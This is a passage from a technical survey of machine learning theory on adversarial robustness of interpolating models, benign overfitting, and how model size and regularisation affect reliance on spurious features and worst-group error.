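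Later work has changed both the assumptions and the number of parameters:

- Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, proved a bound of order √(n/p) for any distribution of inputs within a bounded region. This leaves open that about n parameters are enough for some data.
- *The Price of Robustness* (2026) derives a version for classifiers, which again need about nd parameters to combine low training error with stable, confident predictions.
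- Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, removed the limit on parameter size for two-layer ReLU networks, at the cost of a logarithmic factor. The limit cannot simply be dropped for deeper networks, since Bubeck and Sellke had built three-layer networks with huge weights that break the law.
- Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, replaced isoperimetry with a weaker kind of concentration. The bound keeps its form for smaller models but weakens for models whose complexity far exceeds n.

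The figure of nd parameters therefore depends on how the inputs are distributed, and the right figure for real images remains uncertain.

### Why size is necessary but not sufficient

The law gives a lower limit on L. A model with too few parameters has no smooth fit, but a model with enough parameters may have both smooth and rough fits, and the law does not determine which one training finds. Wu and colleagues state that overparameterisation is necessary but not sufficient for robust interpolation.

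Smooth fits exist at the predicted size. If the training inputs are at least a distance of 1 apart, a model can place a smooth bump at each input, as high as its label and zero beyond that distance. Storing the positions and heights of n bumps in d dimensions takes n(d + 1) numbers, and the slope does not depend on n. Shmalo showed that a two-layer ReLU network of width 2n can also fit well-separated, high-dimensional data with a bounded Lipschitz constant.

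Linear regression cannot reach this size. It has one parameter per input dimension, so p = d and √(nd/p) is always √n, however many features it has. The first worked example has a million parameters for 1,000 examples, a thousand times as many as it needs to fit them, but nd is a billion. Its weight vector has a length of about √1,000·σ, or 32σ, which matches the law's lower limit up to constant and logarithmic factors. Hao and Zhang's result for linear models is therefore consistent with the law.

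A wide network with far more than nd parameters, where n is the number of training examples and d is the input dimension, is large enough to fit the training data exactly with a smooth function. But training that barely moves the weights reaches a fit with diverging adversarial risk. More parameters would not help unless training also favoured smoother fits.

Smoothness does not guarantee accuracy either. In high dimensions, the model made of bumps outputs zero on almost every new input, so it is smooth and fits the noise but has learned nothing. Bubeck and Sellke left the link between their law and robust test error as an open problem. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) established part of that link. If a model with Lipschitz constant L fits its training labels exactly, its squared error on training inputs attacked within radius r is at most (Lr)². Its expected squared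 error against test labels with noise variance σ² is at least σ², even without an attack. With L = 1, r = 0.1 and σ² = 0.25, the bounds are 0.01 and 0.25. A low robust training error is therefore no evidence of a low robust test error, although the gap guaranteed by these bounds comes entirely from test noise that no model could predict.

The law of robustness applies only to models whose training error is below the noise level, so it doesn't apply if training stops at that level, even without extra parameters. Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments in which such early stopping improved robustness.

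### The best possible interpolator

A minimum-norm fit might be fragile only because it is a poor choice among exact fits. Peng and Yang excluded this explanation for inputs with few dimensions by calculating a minimax rate, the error of the best possible method on the hardest true function it might face. They considered functions with a known degree of smoothness s, which roughly counts how many derivatives stay bounded. For s ≥ 1, the best interpolator has an adversarial risk of order

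r² + n^(−2s/(2s + d)) + E[largest squared label error within r of a new input].

The first two terms apply to any method. The first arises because the true function itself changes within the range of input changes available to the attacker, and the second is the usual error from learning from n examples. The third term arises only when the model interpolates the training data.

The proof of the third term uses only one true function, the constant zero. A model that fits noisy labels of this function exactly has an error at each training point equal to the label noise there, so an attacker can move an input to the training point within reach that has the largest error. This holds however the model behaves between training points. The matching upper bound comes from a smooth estimate modified only at the training points or in very small neighbourhoods around them.

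The third term also explains the curse of sample size. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and r = 0.01. With 1,000 examples, an attacker can choose from about 20 label errors, and the largest squared error is about 5σ² on average. With 10,000 examples, the attacker can choose from about 200, and the largest squared error is about 9σ² on average. A method that averages nearby labels benefits from the extra data because the errors cancel.

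In Peng and Yang's simulations with the function x + cos(3x) and r = 0.1, raising n from 80 to 300 lowered the adversarial error of a smoothing method from 0.191 to 0.121. For a related method that fits every label exactly, the error rose from 1.233 to 2.246.

Unless the attack is tiny, even the best model that fits every label to within a fixed tolerance is less robust than one that need not fit the labels at all. To match its robustness, the tolerance must grow like √(log n). The largest of n Gaussian errors grows at the same rate, so a tolerance this wide lets the model ignore nearly all of the noise.

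The same pattern appeared in a neural network trained on 300 cars to predict fuel economy from weight and horsepower. Between the 30th and the 1,000th pass through the data, the ordinary test error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681. The error under attacks of size 0.1 more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042, and it reached its minimum earlier in training than the ordinary error did. The error under attack grew less when the network used all the available features, which fits the theory that label errors are harder to reach in higher dimensions. The experiment cannot separate the effect of fitting noise from the effects of other changes late in training.

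### Harm without label noise

Noise is not the only reason why an exact fit can be less robust than a looser one. Donhauser, Țifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, studied linear regression with perfectly correct labels and independent Gaussian features of equal variance. The attacker could change an input only in directions perpendicular to β, so that the correct answer stayed the same. If ‖β‖ = 1, R is the excess error and P is the squared length of the part of w perpendicular to β, the adversarial risk for large n and d approaches

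R + r²P + r√(8PR/π).

The minimum-norm fit has R = 1 − n/d and P = (n/d)(1 − n/d). With twice as many features as examples and r = 0.4, its adversarial risk is 0.77. The best ridge penalty lowers this to 0.75 because it reduces P from 0.25 to about 0.19, while raising R only from 0.50 to about 0.52. With four times as many features as examples, the risk is 1.02 for the minimum-norm fit and 0.96 with the best ridge penalty. Predicting zero for every input gives a risk of 1, so the minimum-norm fit is slightly worse than that here, even though it fits perfect labels exactly.

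The perpendicular weights are signal that has leaked onto other features. Hao and Zhang are still correct that noiseless fits are robust, because these weights cannot make the risk diverge. Donhauser and colleagues use a stricter test, comparing the exact fit with the best penalised one, and in these cases the difference is small.

Donhauser and colleagues found a similar effect in adversarially trained linear classifiers with eight times as many features as examples. The training attacks could have added noise themselves, since an attack of size 0.1 on every feature moved about 8% of the training examples across the true class boundary. They therefore repeated the experiment with attacks that never cross the boundary, and the penalised classifier was still more robust. Early stopping also improved the robust accuracy of small neural networks on a cleaned set of handwritten 1s and 3s.

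### Models that fit the noise and stay robust

Interpolation can also be compatible with robustness. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, analysed two clouds of points centred at μ and −μ, with a small share η of the labels flipped. Gradient descent with adversarial training fits every label, including the flipped ones. The resulting classifier's error under attack, measured against equally noisy test labels, nonetheless approaches η, which is close to the best possible. The proof requires:

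- a noise rate η below a small constant;
- a dimension d of at least about n² log n, and also well above n‖μ‖²;
- a distance from each centre to the origin, ‖μ‖, that grows faster than d^(1/4) but no faster than √d;
- an attack of bounded size that is smaller than the margin between the classes in the training data.

Simulations with 50 training examples, 10% of them mislabelled, agreed with the third condition. When ‖μ‖ was d^0.3 or d^0.4, the error under attack fell steadily towards 10% as d grew. When ‖μ‖ was d^0.2, it fell at first and then rose. Training error was zero throughout.

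This does not contradict the norm argument, because the two settings count errors differently. In regression, every change in the output adds to the error, whereas a classifier errs only if the sign changes, so a long weight vector does no harm as long as the signal grows with it. With d = 10,000 and ‖μ‖ = d^0.3, the two centres are about 32 apart and the points vary by about 1 in each direction, while the Euclidean simulations used an attack of size 0.1. Such an attack is also too small to move a point onto a mislabelled example, since two random points from these clouds are more than 140 apart. The result shows that fitted noise can be harmless when the classes are far apart compared with the attack. It offers little reassurance for photographs, because images of different classes can be close together. Sanyal and colleagues also found that adversarially trained image networks often leave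 wrong labels unfitted anyway.

In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) proved a related result for a simplified vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how much attention to give each one. In their data, one patch carries the class signal and the others contain random noise. Every label is correct, so the theorem applies to memorised irrelevant patches but does not cover memorised wrong labels.

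Let n be the number of training examples and q the length of the signal patch divided by the typical length of a noise patch. If nq² is at least a constant and the attack on each patch is small compared with the signal, adversarial training brings the robust training loss close to zero, and the robust test error is also very small. With 16 times as many examples, the signal can be four times weaker. Stronger attacks stop the network from learning where to attend. It then behaves like a linear model, which trains more slowly and needs more data or a stronger signal. Once the attack on each patch is as large as the signal itself, every classifier has a robust error of at least 25%.

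In experiments with 2 to 22 artificial training examples, the boundary between success and failure followed a constant value of nq², as the theorem predicts. Zhang, Ding and colleagues found the same pattern after adding random noise to images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a small version of ImageNet. The models they tested included a standard vision transformer, which also showed the pattern.

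## Model size and reliance on spurious features

A spurious feature can make a model fail on ordinary inputs, without any attacker. For example, a model that relies on backgrounds sees a waterbird photographed in a forest and classifies it as a landbird. Larger models usually have lower average error than smaller ones, but on photographs like this they do better in some experiments and much worse in others.

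### Waterbirds and CelebA

In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues varied model size on two datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs, and the task was to tell blonde hair from other colours. Gender is the spurious feature, because few of the blonde people in the training set are men. For CelebA, the researchers trained a small image network and raised its width from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed the images through a fixed, pretrained network and trained a random features classifier on its output, varying the number of random features, p, from 1 to 10,000.

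Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which large groups dominate. To counter this, Sagawa and colleagues divided each example's loss by its group's share of the training data, which gives all four groups equal total weight. Each of the 56 waterbirds on land then counts about 62 times as much as a landbird on land. The table compares worst-group test errors under this upweighted objective and under ordinary training.

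| Training | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Upweighted, best small model | 25.6% | 26.6% |
| Upweighted, interpolating models | above 60% | 42.4% at best |
| Ordinary, all sizes | above 50% | about 44% |

Average test error fell throughout as model size increased. Under ordinary training, it fell to 4.6% on CelebA and 4.2% on Waterbirds, both with models that interpolated the training data.

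The best small models could not fit their training data. The one for Waterbirds had 90 random features and misclassified 17.7% of its worst training group. The interpolating models classified every training photograph correctly, yet they failed on new blonde men and on new waterbirds on land, the smallest group in each dataset. They had memorised the minority examples, in which the spurious feature contradicts the label. Their size did not force them to do this, because a large model could have learned the same pattern as the small one and memorised only the examples that did not fit it.

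### Two properties of the data

To find out why large models do not do this, Sagawa and colleagues built an artificial dataset with 3,000 training examples. Each input has 100 core measurements, each equal to the label (+1 or −1) plus noise with variance 100, and 100 spurious measurements, each equal to a second attribute plus noise with variance 1. The attribute matches the label in 90% of the examples. Averaging the core measurements reduces their noise variance to 1, so a classifier that uses only these measurements misclassifies at least 16% of every group.

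With upweighting, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while large models levelled off at about 55%. When the experimenters replaced the spurious measurements with pure noise, the lowest worst-group error came from a large model instead. They then varied two properties of the data:

- The majority share is the fraction of examples in which the attribute matches the label. The higher it was, the more size hurt. At 50%, large models had a lower worst-group error than every small one.
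- The spurious-to-core information ratio is the noise variance of the core measurements divided by that of the spurious ones, 100 in the basic setup. Small models beat large ones only when this ratio was at least about 1.

Average error improved with size at every setting.

### The cost of memorising

Sagawa and colleagues explain these results by how much the model must memorise when it relies on each feature. Their simplified model is linear, with one core feature, one spurious feature and a very large number of irrelevant features whose total variance is T. As in benign overfitting, the model can use the irrelevant features to raise its output on one training example by h and leave its other predictions almost unchanged. This adds h²/T to the squared length of the weight vector.

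Training leads to the widest-margin classifier, which is, up to scale, the weight vector with the smallest norm that gives every training example an output of at least 1 in the direction of its label. Training therefore leads the model to use whichever combination of features keeps the total weight norm needed for memorisation low.

Suppose T = 1 and there are 1,000 training examples, 50 of them in the minority. The spurious feature is exactly +1 or −1, and the core feature is the label plus noise with variance 1.

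A model that uses only the spurious feature, with weight 1, outputs 1 for all 950 majority examples, which need no correction. It outputs −1 for the 50 minority examples, which each need a correction of 2. The squared weight and squared corrections add up to 1 + 50 × 4 = 201.

For a model that uses only the core feature, the noise puts 16% of the examples on the wrong side and leaves many others short of 1. The cheapest weight is about 0.7. Two-thirds of all examples still need some correction at that weight, and the total is about 463. The actual minimum-norm fit combines the two features:

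| Fit | Core weight | Spurious weight | Squared length | Majority test error | Minority test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious feature only | 0 | 1 | 201 | 0% | 100% |
| Core feature only | 0.7 | 0 | 463 | 16% | 16% |
| Minimum-norm | 0.47 | 0.84 | 138 | 0.3% | 78% |

The minimum-norm fit also has the lowest average error of the three, about 4%, compared with 16% for the core feature alone, so by this measure its reliance on the spurious feature looks like an improvement. With a minority of 10% of the examples instead of 5%, the same calculation gives a minority error of about 58%, close to the 55% in the simulation. Once the minority exceeds about 13%, using only the core feature requires a smaller norm than using only the spurious one. Label noise changes the comparison, because a model has to memorise wrong labels whichever feature it uses.

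A small model has too few irrelevant features to memorise the minority training examples. If it relies on the spurious feature, it misclassifies those examples, and upweighting them increases the training loss from these errors.

### The theorem

Sagawa and colleagues proved that the cost of using the spurious feature grows with the number of minority examples, while the cost of using the core feature grows with the number of all examples. From this they derived a theorem about the widest-margin classifier. With enough irrelevant features, its worst-group error is at least 2/3, with high probability, under these conditions:

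- The majority makes up at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples, and there are at least 100 minority examples.
- The core feature has a noise variance of at least 1.
- The spurious feature has a noise variance of at most 1/(16 ln(100M)), where M is the number of majority examples. For M = 200,000 this is about 0.004.
- T is at most M/360,000, which makes memorising expensive.

With no irrelevant features, the upweighted model has a worst-group error below 1/4 as the amount of training data grows. This result assumes that the majority group makes up exactly 2,000/2,001 of the data, the core feature has a variance of 1, and the spurious feature has no noise.

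The theorem requires more than 200,000 examples and a minority of less than 0.05%, whereas the simulations showed the effect with 3,000 examples and a minority of 10%. The theorem shows that the mechanism can produce the failure but gives little idea of how common the failure is. The theory also assumes that models prefer the spurious feature because it is less noisy. Sagawa and colleagues point out that a core feature might be reliable but so complicated that using it requires a long weight vector, and a bird's shape may well be such a feature.

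*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that, under ordinary training, the gap between training and test accuracy is larger for minority groups than for majority groups. This is evidence that real networks memorise minority examples.

### Why upweighting fails and discarding data works

Upweighting minority examples does not change the classifier that an interpolating model eventually reaches. For an example classified correctly with a large output m, the usual loss is about e^(−m). Multiplying this by 19, the ratio of majority to minority examples in the worked case, gives about e^(−(m − 2.9)), since ln 19 is about 2.9. The weight therefore has about the same effect as subtracting 2.9 from the outputs of minority examples. Once the model separates the training data, further training increases all the outputs without limit, so this subtraction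 matters less and less. In the limit, the weighted and unweighted losses lead to the same widest-margin classifier.

Anything that stops a model's outputs from growing preserves the effect of weighting the training examples. When a strong L2 penalty kept large models from interpolating the training data, upweighting gave them a much lower worst-group error, though their average error rose. On CelebA and the artificial data, a small model still had the lowest worst-group error.

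Discarding majority examples changes the norm penalty for relying on each feature. In the worked case, removing 900 of the 950 majority examples leaves the penalty for the spurious feature at 201, because a model relying on that feature memorises only minority examples. The penalty for the core feature falls from 463 to 47. The minimum-norm fit then gives the spurious feature a weight of about zero.

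Sagawa and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest one, which left 224 of the 4,795 training images for Waterbirds and 3.4% of the data for CelebA. With this reduced data, worst-group error fell as models grew. On CelebA, a large network trained on the reduced data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the data with upweighting. Their average errors were almost equal, at 11.1% and 11.3%, but both were more than twice the 4.6% from ordinary training. Discarding data also requires a group label for every training example.

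### Ordinary training and pretrained models

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, considered the case in which the groups are unknown. They used ordinary training and varied the depth and width of several kinds of image network and of the language model BERT. The datasets were Waterbirds, CelebA (two tasks) and MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, a model judges whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, and negation words are the spurious feature because they are more common in contradictions.

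Larger models did not have a higher worst-group error in any of these settings. For networks trained from scratch, the error stayed about the same as size increased. For pretrained networks, it fell with size on Waterbirds and MultiNLI and stayed about the same on CelebA. On Waterbirds, a pretrained network with 152 layers had a worst-group error about 18% lower than one with 18 layers.

These results don't contradict the earlier ones. Sagawa and colleagues also found that ordinary training gives a high worst-group error at every model size. Even a small model trained this way relies on the spurious feature, because the minority contributes little to its average loss, and this leaves little room for a larger model to do worse. Increasing the size raises the worst-group error when the models are trained with upweighting, which gives small models a low one. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional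 Regression* (2025) likewise distinguishes the result for the upweighted objective from the question of what size does under ordinary training.

The cost argument may also explain why pretraining helps. A network that has already learned to recognise wings and beaks starts with a less noisy core feature. If the core noise variance in the worked case were 0.1 instead of 1, the cost of using only the core feature would fall from 463 to about 11, far below the 201 for the spurious feature. Larger pretrained networks may also have better features because they learned more in pretraining, so the improvement that Pham and colleagues found may not be due only to having more parameters.

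### Balancing classes without group labels

People who don't know the groups can still balance the classes, for example by using as many waterbirds as landbirds. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, tested this on pretrained image and language models trained for unusually long. On CelebA and on CivilComments, a dataset of toxic and non-toxic online comments, giving the smaller class more weight or sampling it more often helped at first, but worst-group accuracy then collapsed, in some cases to no better than without balancing. They attribute this to overfitting on the minority examples in the smaller class, which training repeats or upweights most. Well-timed early stopping seemed to prevent the collapse.

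Discarding examples from the larger class worked well on CelebA, where the only small group, blonde men, is in the smaller class and so loses no examples. It did harm on Waterbirds, where landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.31 to 1, so balancing the classes cuts the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56.

With a suitable balancing method for each dataset, larger models generally did better on the worst group. Worst-group accuracy rose with size by up to 12 percentage points among models that interpolated their training data, and by up to 40 among those that did not. Without balancing, or with the wrong method, larger models did no better or did worse, most clearly on CivilComments. LaBonte and colleagues also repeated Pham and colleagues' experiments on image networks, but with balanced classes. Balancing made the benefit of size much larger on Waterbirds. On CelebA, it raised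 worst-group accuracy at every size but did not change the trend with size.

### When the groups follow different rules

In the artificial data of Sagawa and colleagues, one rule based on the core feature works for everyone. Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, studied a harder case in which the majority and the minority have different true weight vectors. Inputs from the two groups have the same distribution, so even a very large model cannot tell which group an example belongs to. The effect of size on the minority depended on the model and the task:

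- In regression with random features, ordinary training gave a lower or unchanged minority error as the model grew beyond the size needed to interpolate. Maity and colleagues derived the error formula exactly for large models and read this trend from its plots.
- In plain linear regression with little label noise, minority error rose with size.
- In classification with random features, simulations showed that size helped the minority if the angle between the two weight vectors was less than 90°, and hurt it if the angle was greater.

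The angle is related to the information ratio. Suppose the true weights on two features are (1, s) for the majority and (1, −s) for the minority. The angle exceeds 90° exactly when s is greater than 1, which means the feature whose weight changes sign between the groups is stronger than the one whose weight stays the same. Sagawa and colleagues found harm in a similar range, but the comparison is only rough because the inputs in their data differ between groups.

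Maity and colleagues also compared ordinary training with discarding majority data. Discarding helped most when the weight vectors pointed in very different directions and the minority was small. When the vectors were similar, discarding data could make large models slightly worse, because the discarded examples also carried useful information about the minority.

### An adjusted loss

Discarding data is wasteful, and a different loss function can avoid it. Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, analysed a loss that Thrampoulidis and three other researchers had proposed the year before, the vector-scaling loss. For a model output f(x) and an example in group g, it is

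ω_g · log(1 + exp(−Δ_g·y·f(x) + ι_g)).

The weight ω_g is ordinary upweighting, and ι_g shifts the output by a fixed amount, but both effects fade as the outputs grow. The factor Δ_g multiplies the output, so its effect remains. Behnia and colleagues set Δ_g in proportion to the group's share of the data. With 950 majority and 50 minority examples, a minority example's output must then be 19 times as large as a majority example's.

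The theory covers linear classifiers with so many features that they fit every training example's required output exactly. The weight vector is then a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label and by a number that reflects how large its output must be. Under the usual loss, these multipliers are nearly equal. With 950 majority and 50 minority examples, the core parts of the inputs add up to 950 + 50 = 1,000 units. The spurious parts add up to 950 − 50 = 900, because they have the opposite sign in the minority. On a new minority example, the spurious part is subtracted from the core part, which leaves a signal of 100. On a new majority example, the two add up to 1,900.

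The adjusted loss multiplies the minority inputs by 19. The core parts now add up to 950 + 950 = 1,900 and the spurious parts to 950 − 950 = 0, so the signal is 1,900 for both groups. However, the larger multipliers also increase the random part of the output by a factor of about 4.4. With 100 million features of unit variance, and core and spurious mean vectors with a squared length of 2,500 each, the minority error falls from about 21% to 0.03%. The majority error rises from almost zero to the same 0.03%.

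Behnia and colleagues proved that with this loss, the worst-group error goes to zero as p grows, however small the minority's share. They also proved that without the factor Δ_g, the error can stay above a positive constant when the minority is small and the spurious feature is strong. If a small share η of the training labels is wrong, their upper bound on the error with the adjusted loss rises by only η, even though the classifier fits every wrong label.

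The proof requires the number of features to be at least of order n² log n and the core feature to be at least as strong as the spurious one. The artificial data of Sagawa and colleagues would not satisfy the second condition, because its spurious feature is far less noisy than the core feature. The combined squared length of the two means must also be much larger than √p but no larger than about p/n. The proof uses a simplified, exponential version of the loss, and training requires group labels.

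### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Ordinary training still fails on small groups. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports worst-group accuracies below 10% in several cases. In one artificial example, the trained model made almost no use of the core feature.

Large networks can do much better with a suitable training objective. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares training methods for a pretrained 50-layer network with more than 20 million parameters. Group DRO minimises the loss on whichever group is currently doing worst. The paper's proposed method penalises the classifier for relying on differences between groups of the same class, such as waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water.

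| Method | Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | CelebA, worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1% | 62.6% |
| Group DRO | 78.6% | 89.0% |
| Group DRO with the added penalty | 91.2% | 91.4% |

With the penalty, average accuracy was 92.1% on Waterbirds and 92.7% on CelebA, so the gap between the average and the worst group nearly disappeared. A network with thousands of parameters per training image can therefore do well on the minority. However, the networks trained for a fixed number of steps rather than until they fitted every example, so these results do not show whether a network that interpolates the data can do the same.

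*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) is the broadest test of model size, covering 194 public models that match images to written descriptions. The models have 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and were not trained on the task. Besides CelebA, the paper uses UrbanCars, in which both the background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, can suggest the wrong type of car. The rank correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.68 on ImageNet, 0.48 for the worst group on CelebA and 0.05 for the worst group on UrbanCars.

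Sarridis and colleagues also made 26 comparisons in which only model size differed. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of them. On UrbanCars, the larger model's worst-group accuracy was 4.2 points lower on average, but it was higher in 12 comparisons and lower in 13. In one model family, it fell from 82.4% to 34.4% and then rose to 50.4% as the models grew. These mixed results are better evidence that size does not reliably help than that it does harm. The correlation also depends on how the descriptions are worded, and was 0.19 with a different set.

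Model size correlated more strongly with accuracy when the misleading cues agreed with the correct answer. On UrbanCars, the correlation was 0.52 for images in which both cues matched the car and 0.16 for images in which both conflicted with it. The amount of training data correlated with accuracy about equally in the two cases (0.53 and 0.54). Data quality also seemed to matter. Models trained on one carefully filtered dataset of about two billion images averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this gap to filtering alone, but the two sets of models also differed in design.

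These models learned from as many as 12.8 billion image-text pairs and did not have to fit any labels for cars or hair, so the memorisation argument does not apply to them directly. *$A^2$* (2026) points to another way size can matter. In image transformers pretrained without labels, the last layer locates the main object substantially better in smaller models than in larger ones. Larger models locate it in earlier layers, and using one of those layers recovers part of the difference.

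## Measuring spurious-feature use with exact formulas

Worst-group error shows that a model fails on unusual backgrounds, but it combines the effect of relying on the background with every other source of error. For linear regression, theorists can calculate this reliance separately, using exact formulas that show how it depends on the regularisation penalty, the variance of the spurious feature and, for random features models, the model's size.

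### Swapping the core feature

Suppose each input has a core part x and a spurious part s, and the model outputs f(x, s). *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, a 2025 paper by Simone Bombari and Marco Mondelli, replaces x with the core part x̃ of an unrelated example and defines

C = Cov(f(x̃, s), y),

where y is still the label of the original example. In the bird task, this means keeping the lake, pasting in a random bird and checking whether the output still goes with the label of the bird that was there before. A model that ignores the background has C = 0. If the labels +1 and −1 are equally common and 95% of birds are on their usual background, a model that outputs only the background has C = 0.9.

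A model with a large C must make errors when the core and spurious features are independent. If outputs and labels have mean 0 and variance 1, the squared error on such data is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²). This is 1.13 for C = 0.9 but only 0.04 for C = 0.2, so the bound is weak unless the model relies heavily on the spurious feature.

### The formula for ridge regression

Let β be the true weights, which are zero on all spurious features, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the whole input. When the numbers of examples and features are both large and in a fixed proportion, the C of a ridge regression is close to

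C = βᵀΣ(Σ + τI)⁻¹PΣβ,

where P keeps the spurious entries of a vector and sets the core entries to zero. The vector (Σ + τI)⁻¹Σβ contains the average fitted weights, and Σβ contains each feature's covariance with the label. C therefore multiplies the average weight on each spurious feature by that feature's covariance with the label, and adds up the products.

The effective penalty τ is the positive solution of

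λ = τ(n − k), with k = v₁/(v₁ + τ) + v₂/(v₂ + τ) + …,

where v₁, v₂, … are the variances of the input along its different directions. A direction adds almost 1 to k if its variance is far above τ and almost nothing if it is far below, so k is roughly the number of directions that the model fits freely. With many more examples than features, τ is close to λ/n. With fewer examples it is larger.

In the simplest case, every core feature has one spurious partner, both have variance 1, their correlation is a, and β has length 1. The formula then reduces to

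C = a²τ/((1 + τ)² − a²).

This is zero at τ = 0, rises to a peak at τ = √(1 − a²) and then falls. The table uses a = 0.8, 100 such pairs, n = 1,000 and σ² = 1. The weights are averages, given as multiples of the true core weight. The last two columns give the excess error on new data with the same correlation and on data where core and spurious features are independent.

| λ | τ | Core weight | Spurious weight | C | Excess error, same correlation | Excess error, independent features |
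|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 172 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| 540 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| 4,850 | 5 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.74 |

Without a penalty, least squares finds the correct weights on average, so the spurious weights average zero. A penalty shifts some weight onto the spurious feature because two correlated features with moderate weights have a smaller squared length than one feature with a large weight. A very strong penalty shrinks the whole output, and C falls with it, but the model still uses the background. At τ = 5 the spurious weight is three-quarters of the core weight, compared with half at τ = 0.6.

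The zero at λ = 0 also requires more examples than features. With the same 200 features but only 100 examples, the minimum-norm interpolator has no explicit penalty, but the equation for τ requires k = 100, which gives τ = 0.6, exactly where C peaks. An interpolating linear model with twice as many features as examples therefore has the largest C that any penalty could produce in this case, whatever the correlation a.

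### The trade-off with test error

In the table, the error on test data with the same correlation is lowest near τ = 0.24, where C is about 0.17 and still rising. The spurious features help there because they carry information about the noisily estimated core weights and the test data preserve the correlation. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* proves that the best penalty for ordinary test error lies in the range where C is positive and increasing, if the core features are uncorrelated with equal variance and n is large enough. In this case the theorem would require n to be about 111,000, but the pattern already holds at n = 1,000.

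The paper checked the trade-off on Color-MNIST, a set of handwritten zeros and ones in which about 93% of the zeros are blue and 93% of the ones are red. The colour is the spurious feature. In linear regression, C was close to zero for very small penalties and grew until λ/n reached about 10. Around λ/n = 0.1, a stronger penalty lowered the test error but raised C.

A lower C can come with a higher error on shifted data, as the last column of the table shows. Reducing τ from 0.24 to 0.1 would lower C from 0.17 to 0.11 but raise the error with independent features from about 0.33 to 0.38. The unpenalised weights are right on average but noisy, especially along directions in which a core feature and its partner differ, because the training inputs vary little there. With enough data this noise disappears, and only the harm from the penalty remains.

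Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied the noisy side of this trade-off. They fitted linear "probes", which are regressions that predict some quantity from a neural network's internal activations, and then altered the activations to see whether the network really used the direction that the probe had found. Along a direction with variance v, the fitted weight is

(covariance with the target)/(v + λ/n).

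In a sample of n training examples, a feature with variance v that is unrelated to the target will still have a covariance with it of about √(v/n) by chance, if the target has variance 1. Without a penalty on the weights, the feature's weight is then about 1/√(vn), which grows without limit as v shrinks.

Emneby and colleagues also trained probes to predict people's birth years from 4,096 activations of Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023, using 8,000 names. The unpenalised probe fitted the years best, with a squared error of 0.07 against 0.25 for a probe with λ = 10,000. But when they replaced the activation along the unpenalised probe's direction with another person's value, the network's predicted decade moved no closer to that person's decade. Using the penalised probe's direction instead roughly halved the error, from 13.7 to 7.1, though a still stronger penalty raised it again. So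 moderate penalties suppress accidental correlations in directions along which the activations vary little, even though they increase reliance on a strong spurious feature that is truly correlated with the core feature.

### Simplicity as variance

People often say that networks prefer spurious features because these are "simple". In ridge regression, simplicity has a precise counterpart in the variance of a feature. If the spurious partner has variance v instead of 1, the formula becomes

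C = a²vτ/((1 + τ)(v + τ) − a²v).

For a = 0.8 and τ = 0.2, C rises from 0.08 at v = 0.25 to 0.16 at v = 1 and 0.21 at v = 4, although the correlation is the same in all three cases. This happens because the penalty acts on weights, and a feature with more variance needs a smaller weight to change the output by the same amount. A sea background is simple in this sense because its pixels turn blue together, which puts most of their variance into a few directions.

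*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* generalises this with an upper bound on C. The bound rises with the largest variance along any spurious direction. It falls as the spurious part has more variance left once the core part is known, because the two are then less tightly linked.

The paper's experiment on the role of variance used 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of boats and trucks, with the central 22 × 22 pixels as the core part and the border as the spurious part. Adding random noise to the border spread its variance more evenly across directions. As the noise increased, C fell and the ordinary test error rose in both linear regression and a random features model. However, the noise also hides the background and weakens its correlation with the label, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of simplicity.

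*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) uses a cleaner manipulation, varying only the brightness of one spurious pixel in images of digits. Ordinary gradient descent learns the dominant feature first, while the optimiser Muon learns both features at the same time. Gradient descent relied more on the digit and did better than Muon when the pixel was faint, but did worse than Muon when the pixel was bright.

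If variance is the problem, rescaling the data should help. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) whitened the last-layer features of trained networks before fitting a new classifier. Whitening transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points without any group labels. Scaling each feature separately to variance 1, which leaves the correlations in place, did much worse.

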